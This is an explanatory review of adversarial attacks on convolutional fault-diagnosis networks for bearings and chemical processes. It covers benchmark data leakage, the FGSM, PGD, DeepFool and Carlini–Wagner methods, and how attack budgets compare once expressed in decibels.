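# Adversarial attacks on deep convolutional networks for industrial fault diagnosis, and the defences tested against them

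## What do fault-diagnosis networks do, and what is an adversarial example?

Fault diagnosis means using sensor data to decide whether a machine or an industrial process is healthy and, if not, which fault it has. For decades engineers did this with signal processing, expert rules and hand-picked features. Over the past ten years or so, many researchers have turned to convolutional networks, a type of neural network that slides short filters along its input. These networks often pick the right fault more than 99% of the time on laboratory recordings. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the sensor data so that the network gives a wrong answer. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, and by 2021 several groups had tried them on fault-diagnosis networks.

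### From a vibrating bearing to a label

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft on caged balls that run between an inner and an outer ring, called races. *CGML++*, a paper on detecting bearing faults, gives recent estimates that bearing failures account for 30 to 50% of breakdowns in rotating machinery. When a ball rolls over a pit in one of the races, it strikes the edge, and according to *A Hybrid Feature Model and Deep-Learning-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, each strike adds a weak signature to the vibration. An accelerometer on the housing records that vibration thousands of times a second.

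A diagnosis network takes in a recording one window, or stretch of consecutive readings, at a time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis*, used windows of 2,048 readings, and many later studies used the same length. At 12,000 readings a second, each window lasts about 0.17 seconds. The shaft in their data takes roughly 400 readings to turn once, so a window covers about five turns, and a defect that a ball strikes on every turn shows up several times. Zhang and colleagues overlapped the windows to get enough training data. A recording of 60,000 readings yields 57,953 windows if each starts one reading after the previous one.

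Researchers scale each window before it goes into the network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) scaled every reading to between 0 and 1. This scaling sets the unit in which they later measure the size of an attack.

The network then assigns the window to one of ten classes. One class is "healthy", and the other nine are ball, inner-race and outer-race faults, each at three sizes (0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches across). The network outputs ten positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class, and the diagnosis is the class with the largest number. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the number for the correct class is small.

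### The two architectures that recur

The basic operation in these networks is the one-dimensional convolution. The network lines up a kernel, which is a short list of weights, with the first few readings of the window, multiplies each reading by its weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It then moves the kernel along by a fixed number of readings, called the stride, and repeats the calculation. Because the weights stay the same at every position, the result is large wherever the signal has a shape that matches the kernel. The network then usually sets negative results to zero and applies max-pooling, which keeps only the larger of each neighbouring pair and so halves the length.

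Zhang and colleagues called their network WDCNN, for a deep convolutional network with wide first-layer kernels. Its first layer has sixteen kernels, each 64 readings wide, which move sixteen readings at a time and turn the 2,048 readings into 128 positions with sixteen values each. Four more convolutional layers follow, with kernels three positions wide. Pooling after each layer shortens the sequence until three positions with 64 values each remain. The network ends with a fully connected layer of 100 units and the ten-way output.

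A very short kernel in the first layer reacts easily to the high-frequency noise of a factory floor. A network built only from kernels of width three would also have to be extremely deep to cover a long vibration signal. With a wide first layer, each value that reaches the fully connected layer depends on about 1,500 readings, or nearly four turns of the shaft. Zhang and colleagues wanted this span to be longer than one turn and shorter than the window. They trained the network on clean recordings and tested it on recordings with added random noise, at signal-to-noise ratios from −4 to 10 decibels (at 0 decibels, noise and signal have equal power). Average accuracy was 55.37% with first-layer kernels 16 readings wide and 90.51% with kernels 112 readings wide.

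The second architecture is the temporal convolutional network, or TCN. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, gave it its standard form as a general tool for sequences, with no thought of machinery. Its convolutions are causal, which means that the output for time *t* depends only on readings from time *t* and earlier. That suits monitoring, where later readings do not exist yet. They are also dilated: the kernel skips readings at a regular interval *d*. For a kernel *f* with three weights the output at time *s* is

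F(s) = f(0)·x(s) + f(1)·x(s − d) + f(2)·x(s − 2d)

With *d* = 1 this is an ordinary convolution. If *d* doubles from layer to layer, three layers (with dilations 1, 2 and 4) cover 15 readings and five layers cover 63, while five undilated layers cover only 11. Bai and colleagues group the convolutions in pairs and add each pair's input to its output, so each pair only has to learn a correction to its input. This keeps deep versions trainable.

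TCNs are also used in bearing diagnosis, but the attack study that relies on them most concerns a chemical plant. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) trained a TCN with about 152,000 weights, a fully connected network with about 3.5 million, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. All three reached similar accuracy on unaltered data (90% for the TCN, 89% and 91% for the others), and the TCN ran fastest.

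### The two main test beds

Nearly all the bearing work uses recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes the rig. The experimenters used electric sparks to cut single pits, 0.007 to 0.040 inches across, into good bearings, which they fitted to a two-horsepower motor. Accelerometers, held by magnets to the top of the motor housing at the drive end and the fan end, took 12,000 readings a second, and 48,000 for some drive-end faults. The motor ran under loads of zero to three horsepower, and its speed fell from 1,797 to 1,730 revolutions per minute as the load rose, according to the university's *Normal Baseline Data*. Chen and Yan, like Zhang and colleagues, used the 12,000-a-second recordings. The data set is still a standard benchmark in 2026. In *Advancing machine fault diagnosis*, however, Vashishtha, Chauhan and colleagues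 (2025) warn that it was not designed for machine learning and that careless use gives results with little meaning.

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a realistic model of a chemical plant. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) describes it compactly. Four reactants pass through a reactor, condenser, separator, recycle compressor and stripper, and come out as two products and a by-product; an eighth substance is inert. The simulator logs 52 variables. Twenty-two are continuous measurements such as pressures, temperatures, levels and flows, and 19 are chemical analyses that arrive only every 6 to 15 minutes. The other 11 are the plant's control actions, such as valve positions, so the common phrase "52 sensors" is slightly inaccurate. The faults include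 sudden changes in the feed, random swings in the cooling water, a slow drift in reaction speed, and valves that stick.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues use a version with 20 fault types. The attack benchmark uses a larger one with 28 fault types and six operating modes (Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn, 2021, *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems*). The Technical University of Denmark (DTU), which hosts the data, lists 500 simulated runs per fault, but Pozdnyakov and colleagues give 100. Both describe runs of 100 hours with one reading every three minutes, or 2,000 time steps.

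Pozdnyakov and colleagues cut these runs into windows of 32 steps, so each window holds 96 minutes of data from 52 channels, or 1,664 numbers. A bearing window holds about as many numbers, but from one channel over a fraction of a second. For each window, their network has to identify which fault, if any, is present at the last step. They rescaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1.

### What makes an input adversarial

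Take a window *x* that a network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a second window, *x* + δ, which differs from *x* by a small and deliberately chosen disturbance δ and which the same network classifies wrongly. To keep the disturbance small, researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single reading:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading *i*

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on test data that nobody has tampered with. Attacked accuracy is its accuracy on the same data after a stated attack with a stated budget.

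The budget ε is in the units of the scaled data, so budgets from different papers are hard to compare. In Chen and Yan's data, readings run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.05 is 5% of the full range. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the same budget is 5% of a standard deviation. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested budgets up to 0.3, a range they chose because they thought an attack should escape both human and automatic checks.

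An adversarial example differs from a noisy one in that the direction of each change is chosen. Suppose a kernel has 64 weights, each of magnitude 0.1, and each reading can change by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel and the kernel's output typically shifts by about 0.008. If each change has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by, all 64 effects add up and the output shifts by 0.064, eight times as far. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument for whole networks, proposing that they are too close to linear to resist such changes. They changed the label an image classifier gave to a picture by adding a pattern too faint to notice. The signs in the pattern came from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each input value. A network like WDCNN can therefore cope well with random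 noise and still be vulnerable to a much weaker disturbance computed for it.

A person can judge whether a change to a picture is small by looking at it. This is harder with vibration signals because, as Chen and Yan point out, the human ear can extract very little of the crucial information in them. The researcher therefore picks the budget for sensor data, meaning the largest change allowed, by convention, and an engineer or an alarm system might still notice a change within it.

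### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by, among other things, the stage at which they happen and the attacker's knowledge and goals. The attacks at issue here happen after training, when the finished network receives its inputs. (In a poisoning attack, by contrast, somebody corrupts the training data.)

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network, and the main division is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker has no access to the network's internals. Definitions of black-box access vary. Chen and Yan allow the attacker to use only the model's output, while Pozdnyakov and colleagues allow a limited number of queries. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating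 practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, start from an attacker who knows nothing about the target. In a transfer attack, such an attacker obtains or trains a stand-in network, called a surrogate model, computes the disturbance on it, and sends the result to the real system, hoping it works there too. Kim and colleagues regard this as the realistic case, because a plant would normally keep its diagnosis model on a protected server.

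An untargeted attack tries to make the network give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to make it give a particular one. In fault diagnosis, the most worrying targeted attack makes the network classify a faulty machine as healthy.

An attacker can alter the signal from a damaged bearing so that the network labels it normal, and the engineers then skip the inspection and the machine breaks down. An attacker can also alter the signal from a sound machine so that the network raises an alarm, and the operator stops production for unnecessary maintenance. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two outcomes, safety accidents and the cost of needless shutdowns.

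Attacked accuracy does not measure either harm directly. If an attack makes the network mistake a small inner-race fault for a larger one, accuracy falls, but a mechanic would still open the machine and find the damage. On the CWRU data, Chen and Yan's attacks easily converted one fault type into another but seldom converted a fault into "normal". Ten-class accuracy can therefore fall steeply while few faults are hidden, so a reader needs to know which classes the network wrongly predicted.

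### Other uses of the word "adversarial"

Most fault-diagnosis papers that use the word "adversarial" use it to describe a method that trains two networks against each other, not attacks. They apply this method to two practical problems.

Fault data is scarce. Operators rarely let a machine run while it is broken, as Vashishtha and colleagues note, so healthy recordings far outnumber faulty ones. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can help fill the gap. One network generates artificial signals, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first improves until the difference is hard to detect. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) covers many uses of GANs to enlarge bearing data sets. One study it covers balanced its vibration data this way before training a classifier. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified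 Fault Probabilities Using PR-GAN* (2026) concerns artificial signals that a diagnosis model should rate at a chosen probability of fault.

The other problem is that a network trained under one working condition, such as a particular motor load, often does worse under another. In domain-adversarial learning, one part of the network extracts features from the signal while a second part, the domain discriminator, learns to tell whether those features come from the old condition or the new one. The first part is trained to make the second fail, which leaves features common to both conditions. *Adversarial adaptive 1-D convolutional neural networks for bearing fault diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of this kind, built to keep accuracy up when the load changes rather than to resist attacks.

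The name of the best-known defence, "adversarial training", also has two meanings. In security research, it means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *A novel adversarial learning framework in deep convolutional neural network* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists "adversarial training" as a keyword, but its method trains the convolutional layers against an added classifier to avoid overfitting when labelled data are few.

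## How reliable are the laboratory accuracies that attacks are compared with?

Studies of attacks usually report accuracy before and after the attack and treat the difference as the damage. On bearing data, accuracy before the attack is often above 99%. Since 2021, several research groups have found that figures this high depend on how researchers divide the recordings into training and test data. The same networks are far less accurate on bearings absent from the training data.

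### How training data can end up in the test set

Data leakage is a link between the inputs and the correct labels that comes from how researchers collected or divided the data and would not exist in real use. The clearest example is overlapping windows cut from one recording. Two 2,048-reading windows that start one reading apart share 2,047 readings. If a researcher shuffles such windows before setting some aside for testing, nearly every test window has a near-copy in the training set. Windows that do not overlap still share the same bearing, mounting, load and sensor.

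Leakage can also come from using the same bearing in training and testing. The CWRU experimenters made one damaged bearing for each fault type and size at each end of the motor, and ran each bearing at four loads. Many researchers train a network on one load and test it on another, to see whether it still works when the load changes. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) pointed out in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* that this puts the same physical bearings in both the training and test sets. The motor's speed also varies by less than 4% between no load and full load, so the signals hardly change.

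*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) shows how leakage affects accuracy by simulating 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three weak features that indicated a fault and 48 strong ones that each identified a single bearing. The best possible rule using only the fault features is right 90.3% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, exceeded this when the test samples came from the training bearings, because it had learned which bearings were faulty. It also scored higher than a small decision tree in that test, but the tree did better on new bearings once there were at least four bearings to train on.

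In the usual ten-class CWRU task (healthy, plus three fault types at three sizes), no split can keep the training and test bearings separate while including every class in both sets. Each faulty class has only one bearing at each end of the motor, and the rig had a single pair of healthy bearings. A network that separates a 0.007-inch inner-race fault from a 0.014-inch one may therefore only be telling two bearings apart. In *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) found no relation between fault size and their network's scores, and suggested that predicting fault size from these data may be impossible.

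In the Tennessee Eastman data, windows from the same simulated run also resemble each other, so each run must go entirely into either the training set or the test set to avoid leakage.

### The CWRU data tested on unseen bearings

Before anyone retested the networks, Smith and Randall had examined the CWRU recordings in 2015 with three established diagnostic techniques. Rosa and colleagues report that Smith and Randall found relatively few recordings with the classical signs of their fault, and many with signs of mechanical looseness. Some recordings could not be diagnosed with any of the three techniques. Smith and Randall also suspected that taking the rig apart and reassembling it to change a bearing affected the results more than the size of the fault did. A network that scores 99% on such data may be detecting differences in how the rig was assembled.

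*Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis (Hendriks, 2021), reports in full the experiments behind the 2022 paper. Hendriks merged the three fault sizes, which left seven classes: healthy, and three fault types at each end of the motor. He first trained four networks on one load and tested them on another. Then he trained them on one fault size and tested them on another, so that they had never seen the faulty bearings in the test. From the first test to the second, the average accuracy of ResNet, a deep network that he adapted from image recognition, fell from 95.0% to 53.1%, and that of WDCNN, which used raw vibration signals, fell from 90.6% to 36.2%. Guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. The signals changed much more between sizes than between loads. For outer-race faults at the drive end, the standard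 deviation of the kurtosis (a measure of how spiky a signal is) was 1.6 across the load groups and 14.3 across the size groups.

These drops have a second possible cause. Splitting by size left one bearing per fault class to train on, where splitting by load had left three, so the networks may have done worse partly because they saw less variety. Vieira and colleagues removed this confusion by training a network once and changing only the test set. They trained WDCNN on three drive-end recordings, one for each fault type, all at the same load and fault size. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the network gives a window with a certain fault a higher score than a window without it. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over fault types and over twelve such training sets, the AUROC was 100% on the same bearings at other loads and 63.2% on bearings with other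 fault sizes. Since the network was identical in both tests, poorer training cannot explain the gap. (The test bearings did have faults of a different size, which may account for some of it.)

Three recordings are very little to learn from, and accuracy is higher with larger training sets. With 12 of the 18 faulty bearings in training, WDCNN still reached only 63.2% on raw vibration, but 74.5% on the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 85.1% using features that engineers calculate by hand. Rosa and colleagues got 91.1% from a ResNet pre-trained on photographs, with a different split that kept the healthy pair entirely in the test set. Using only half of each recording lowered the score to 90.4%, but training on one third of the faulty bearings instead of two thirds lowered it to 79.8%.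 Even the 91.1% network would be awkward to use in a factory, because with thresholds set to catch 90% of faults, its false-alarm rate was 9% for ball faults, 15% for inner-race faults and 16.5% for outer-race faults.

The size of the effect depends on the data set. Vieira and colleagues repeated their fixed-network test on two other data sets, again with WDCNN on raw vibration. On data from Paderborn University in Germany, the AUROC was 54.3% on unseen bearings, 86.9% on known bearings in a new operating condition, and 98.6% on repeat recordings of known bearings in a known condition. The gap was much smaller on data from the University of Ottawa, where the AUROC was 87.3% for unseen bearings and 90.2% for known ones. Every Ottawa bearing was recorded first healthy and then at two stages of damage, so knowing which bearing it is does not reveal whether it is damaged. However, the original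 study of the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict separation of bearings, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

Researchers have been slow to change their practice. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not report its method. All 18 reported results above 94%.

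An attack still changes a network's answers when data leakage has inflated its baseline accuracy. But the network may be losing its ability to recognise bearings it saw in training, which is of little use in a plant that replaces its bearings. None of these re-evaluations included an attack, so they don't show whether a network trained on many different bearings would be harder to fool.

### New loads, speeds and machines

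Plants change speed, load and product, and a model trained in one operating condition can become unreliable or fail completely in another, according to *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, a survey of about 200 studies by Han, Liu and colleagues (2024). How much accuracy it loses depends on what changes. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 conference paper by Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, compares six kinds of change using one procedure. Each recording is kept entirely on one side of the split between training and test data. The score, macro-F1, combines missed faults and false alarms for each class and averages the results over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score.

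| Change between training and test | Data | Best neural network's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New load, same bearings | CWRU | 1.000 |
| New fault size, so new bearings | CWRU | 0.512 |
| New sampling rate | CWRU | 0.363 |
| New operating condition | Paderborn | 0.537 |
| Artificial damage in training, wear damage in test | Paderborn | 0.637 |
| New bearings | Paderborn | 0.326 |

The perfect score for a new load means little, because the test speed of 1,730 revolutions per minute is only 20 below the nearest training speed. On the Paderborn data, where the training speed was 1,500 revolutions per minute and the test speed was 900, the score fell to 0.537. The low score for a new sampling rate is partly due to the set-up. Knap and colleagues trained on 12,000 readings a second and tested on 48,000 without resampling, so a test window covered a quarter as much time as a training window. An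 engineer could correct that before running the network.

The score of 0.326 for new Paderborn bearings is close to what guessing among four classes would give. Accuracy can also drop when the faults are at a new position on the same motor. In a 2023 study that Rosa and colleagues summarise, Abburi and co-workers trained simple classifiers on drive-end faults from the CWRU motor and tested them on fan-end faults. One classifier's accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 85.8% on a random split. Moving a network to a different machine is harder still, and researchers usually treat it as a separate problem with its own techniques.

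### Random noise

Researchers often test robustness by adding random noise to the recordings, and here the networks do well. Ding and Jia (2026), in *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, reported 99.75% accuracy on untouched CWRU data and 92.50% at a signal-to-noise ratio of −4 decibels, where the noise has about 2.5 times the power of the signal. WDCNN scored about one point lower at −4 decibels. On the Paderborn data, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Net*, reported 100% without noise, 99.4% at 0 decibels and 96.5% at −8 decibels, where the noise has more than six times the signal's power. (One sentence in their text puts the last figure at 93.3%.)

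Both studies made the test easier in two ways. First, they adapted training to the noise. Ding and Jia added noise during training, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained the original WDCNN only on clean recordings. LSR-Net changes how it trains when the noise is stronger than the signal, so its user has to know the noise level in advance. Second, neither study describes keeping the training and test bearings separate. Ding and Jia divided windows at random from recordings at a single load, and Lee, Shin and colleagues divided their segments 8:1:1. Their results therefore show that a network can recognise, through heavy noise, a bearing it was trained on. In a test without noise on nearly the same Paderborn bearings, WDCNN's accuracy was close to chance when the test bearings had not been used in training.

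A network can also do well under random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. A noise test measures how often the network is right when the disturbance is drawn at random, but an attacker needs only one disturbance that works and can use the network's gradient to find it. A window of 2,048 readings can change in an enormous number of ways, and the network may classify almost all of them correctly but fail on the few an attacker would choose.

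The usual protections against noise also depend on the noise being random. Random errors largely cancel in a wide first-layer kernel, but errors chosen by an attacker may not. Ding and Jia's network has a second branch that takes the frequency spectrum as input, because the peaks caused by a fault still stand out when random noise raises all frequencies about equally. An attacker can instead change the signal at the frequencies the network relies on.

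### Four accuracies to keep apart

Accuracy on a leaky split is measured on windows from recordings or bearings that also supplied training windows. Accuracy on a leak-free split is measured on bearings, or simulated runs, that the network never saw in training. Accuracy on a new operating condition is measured at a load, speed or set-up missing from the training data, and it is only informative if the study also says whether the bearings were new. Attacked accuracy is measured on test data that has been deliberately altered within a stated limit.

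The term "clean accuracy" does not specify which kind of split a study used. On the CWRU data, a clean accuracy of 99% usually comes from a leaky split, and the attacked accuracy then comes from the same split. If an attack cuts that 99% to 40%, the study has measured how easily small changes stop a network from recognising bearings it was trained on. The result cannot be carried over to a plant with new bearings, where the same network might have a clean accuracy nearer to the 53% that Hendriks measured for ResNet.

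## How are gradient-based attacks computed, and how large are the changes they make?

Two accuracies measured under attack are comparable only if the same method computed the changes and the changes were equally large. Most studies of fault-diagnosis networks use one or more of four methods, which researchers developed on images between 2014 and 2017. Converting each study's limit on the size of the changes to decibels puts the limits on one scale.

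All four methods use gradients. During training, backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to calculate the same thing for each input reading. For a bearing window, this gives 2,048 numbers, one for each reading. A positive number means that raising the reading slightly would increase the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it slightly would.

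### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for the window *x* with its correct label *y*, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the readings. The attacker runs the window through the network once, backpropagates once, then adds ε to every reading with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every reading with a negative one.

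The change to each reading depends on the sign of its gradient, not the size. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about the sum of gᵢ·δᵢ over all readings, where gᵢ is the gradient at reading *i*. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so even a reading with a tiny gradient gets the full change.

The targeted version uses the label *t* that the attacker wants, such as "healthy", and reverses the sign:

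x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

This lowers the loss that the network would have if *t* were the right answer.

Choosing the signs of the changes was eight times as effective as using random signs in the earlier example of a 64-weight kernel, and this advantage grows with the number of readings. Suppose a simple linear detector multiplies each of the 2,048 readings in a window by a weight of size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), adds up the products, and reports a fault if the total is above zero. For one faulty window, the total is 1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers every product by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total falls by 2,048 × 0.001, or about 2.05, to about −1.05, so the detector reports a healthy machine.

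With random signs, the sum of the changes has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √2,048, or about 0.045, so the score stays between 0.86 and 1.14 in 99.7% of draws. FGSM moves the score about 45 (√2,048) times as far as a typical random draw of the same size, so random noise would need 2,048 times the power to have a similar effect. Pozdnyakov and colleagues included this kind of noise, which adds +ε or −ε to each reading with equal chance, as the simplest of their six attacks.

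A real network is not linear, so the step is only an approximation. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years after ImageNet*, write that the step guarantees an increase in the loss, but this is true only if it is short enough that the gradient hardly changes over it. Making the step longer may do little extra damage. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked an image classifier on 50,000 pictures. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, but raising the budget to 32 of the 255 brightness levels reduced accuracy only slightly more.

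Researchers disagree about how far linearity explains adversarial examples. A network that sets negative values to zero divides its inputs into many regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim behind FGSM, that networks are too linear, by counting the regions along a line from an input. It found more regions in the FGSM direction than in a random direction, and the adversarial example lay in a different region from the original. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score of the attacker's chosen class rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if the line crosses many regions with similar slopes. A single gradient would then be enough to find a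 harmful direction, but would often miss the most harmful one.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" moves any reading outside the range xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε to the nearest end of that range, where xᵢ is the original reading. For example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, a reading of 0.30 can move anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40. Five upward steps bring it to 0.40, and a sixth leaves it there. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 0.38. FGSM cannot correct itself in this way. The targeted version again replaces *y* with *t* and subtracts the step.

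Kurakin and colleagues started this loop from the original input and ran just enough steps for a reading to reach the edge of the budget. They also used a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes can end in an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The equivalent in bearing diagnosis is mistaking one pit size for another. Their targeted attack aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability.

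*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the random start standard practice. PGD begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat the run from other points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at disturbances that were far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Some disturbances pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM would never do. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, so applying the conjecture to vibration signals is an extrapolation.

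*Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) says that PGD has since become the de facto benchmark for robustness, and that about 40 steps of 2/255 are enough to come close to the worst case on images. Lee and colleagues, whose attack on bearing networks uses the same loop, took ten steps of 0.02 with ε = 0.1. These steps add up to 0.2, enough to move a reading across its whole permitted range. A PGD attack with too few or too short steps may never reach the limit ε, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

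The formula that Chen and Yan print instead clips values to between 0 and 1, the range of the scaled data, and contains no ε. Read literally, it lets an attack change a reading by almost any amount within that range.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change and try to increase the network's error as much as possible within that limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input.

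Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier, for which the answer is exact. The boundary between two classes is then flat, and the shortest way across it is a perpendicular line. For a two-class score f(x) with gradient *w*, the smallest change is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the linear example above, f(x) = 1 and ‖w‖² = 2,048 × 0.0001 = 0.2048, so each reading has to move by about 0.049. That is half the budget that FGSM used.

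DeepFool treats a network's score as linear around the current input, moves the input to where this approximation places the decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it computes the distance to each boundary and moves toward the nearest one. After the last step, it increases the total change by 2%, because the procedure tends to stop exactly on the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM, using the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled the network on 90% of the images. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the size of the image, against 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. On some data sets, FGSM failed on some images even with a very large ε.

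Carlini and Wagner turned the search into a single minimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the disturbance δ small. The second is positive until the network gives the attacker's chosen answer *t*:

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ for i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

The Z values, or logits, are the network's raw class scores before it converts them into numbers that add up to 1. With κ = 0, the attack only needs *t* to have the highest score, while a larger κ requires a wider lead. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The attack fails if *c* is too small, and the disturbance is larger than necessary if *c* is too large, so the attacker tries a series of values and keeps the smallest one that works.

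Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of *f*, and the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst. The usual cross-entropy loss did badly because its gradient is almost zero when a network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class. In their tests, this gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example. The gradients of raw scores do not shrink in this way.

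This attack takes much more computation than FGSM. In the comparison of the seven versions, it tried 20 values of *c* for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 steps in total, while FGSM takes one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the attack as a stronger test of defences than FGSM because of this longer search. Even so, the search gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness. If the attack succeeds with a change of 0.05, the network is no more robust than that, but if it fails, a better attack may still succeed.

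Pozdnyakov and colleagues used DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on the Tennessee Eastman data and limited the changes to the same ε as FGSM and PGD, so that they could plot all the attacks on one scale. Their printed formulas differ from the originals in ways that could weaken the attacks. The DeepFool formula uses the scaling for a limit on each reading but omits the sign function, so each reading in the linear example would move by 0.0005 instead of 0.049. In the Carlini–Wagner formula, their version of *f* compares class numbers instead of class scores, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent. These may be misprints, but if the code contains them too, the benchmark's DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner results understate what the original attacks can do.

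### What a budget means in decibels

Budgets from different papers can be compared by expressing them as signal-to-noise ratios. *Vibration signal analysis for rolling bearings faults diagnosis* defines the signal-to-noise ratio in the usual way, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power. At 20 decibels the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 6 decibels about four times.

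The size of an attack can be measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the original recording as the signal and the disturbance as the noise. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019), which attacks networks that read brain waves, uses this measure. Its calculation assumes that the original recordings contained very little noise, because the true amount was unknown. The same applies to vibration recordings. In that study, random noise of the same strength as the attack did not significantly degrade the networks.

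The bearing and chemical-plant studies do not state their perturbation budgets in decibels, so the conversions below use their published settings, with an assumption wherever a paper leaves one out. FGSM changes almost every reading by exactly ε, so its perturbation has power ε², the most that any attack within the same budget can have.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues scale their signals to an average power of 1, so a budget of 0.06 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 · log₁₀(1 / 0.0036), or about 24 decibels. Their largest budget, 0.3, gives about 10 decibels.

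Lee and colleagues scaled each window separately so that its readings ran from −1 to 1. With this scaling, the signal-to-noise ratio for a given ε depends on the shape of the signal. If a window's highest peak is five times its root-mean-square value, which measures its typical size, that value is 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is then 10 · log₁₀(0.04 / 0.01), or about 6 decibels. A pure sine wave that fills the same range has a root-mean-square value of 0.71, and the same ε gives a ratio of 17 decibels. Damaged bearings tend to produce spikier windows, so this scaling allows the attacker larger changes, relative to the signal, on faulty machines than on smoothly running ones.

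The budget in physical units also varies from window to window. If the original vibration ranged from −5 to 5 g (multiples of the acceleration due to gravity), ε = 0.1 allows a change of 0.5 g. If it ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 g, the same ε allows 0.05 g.

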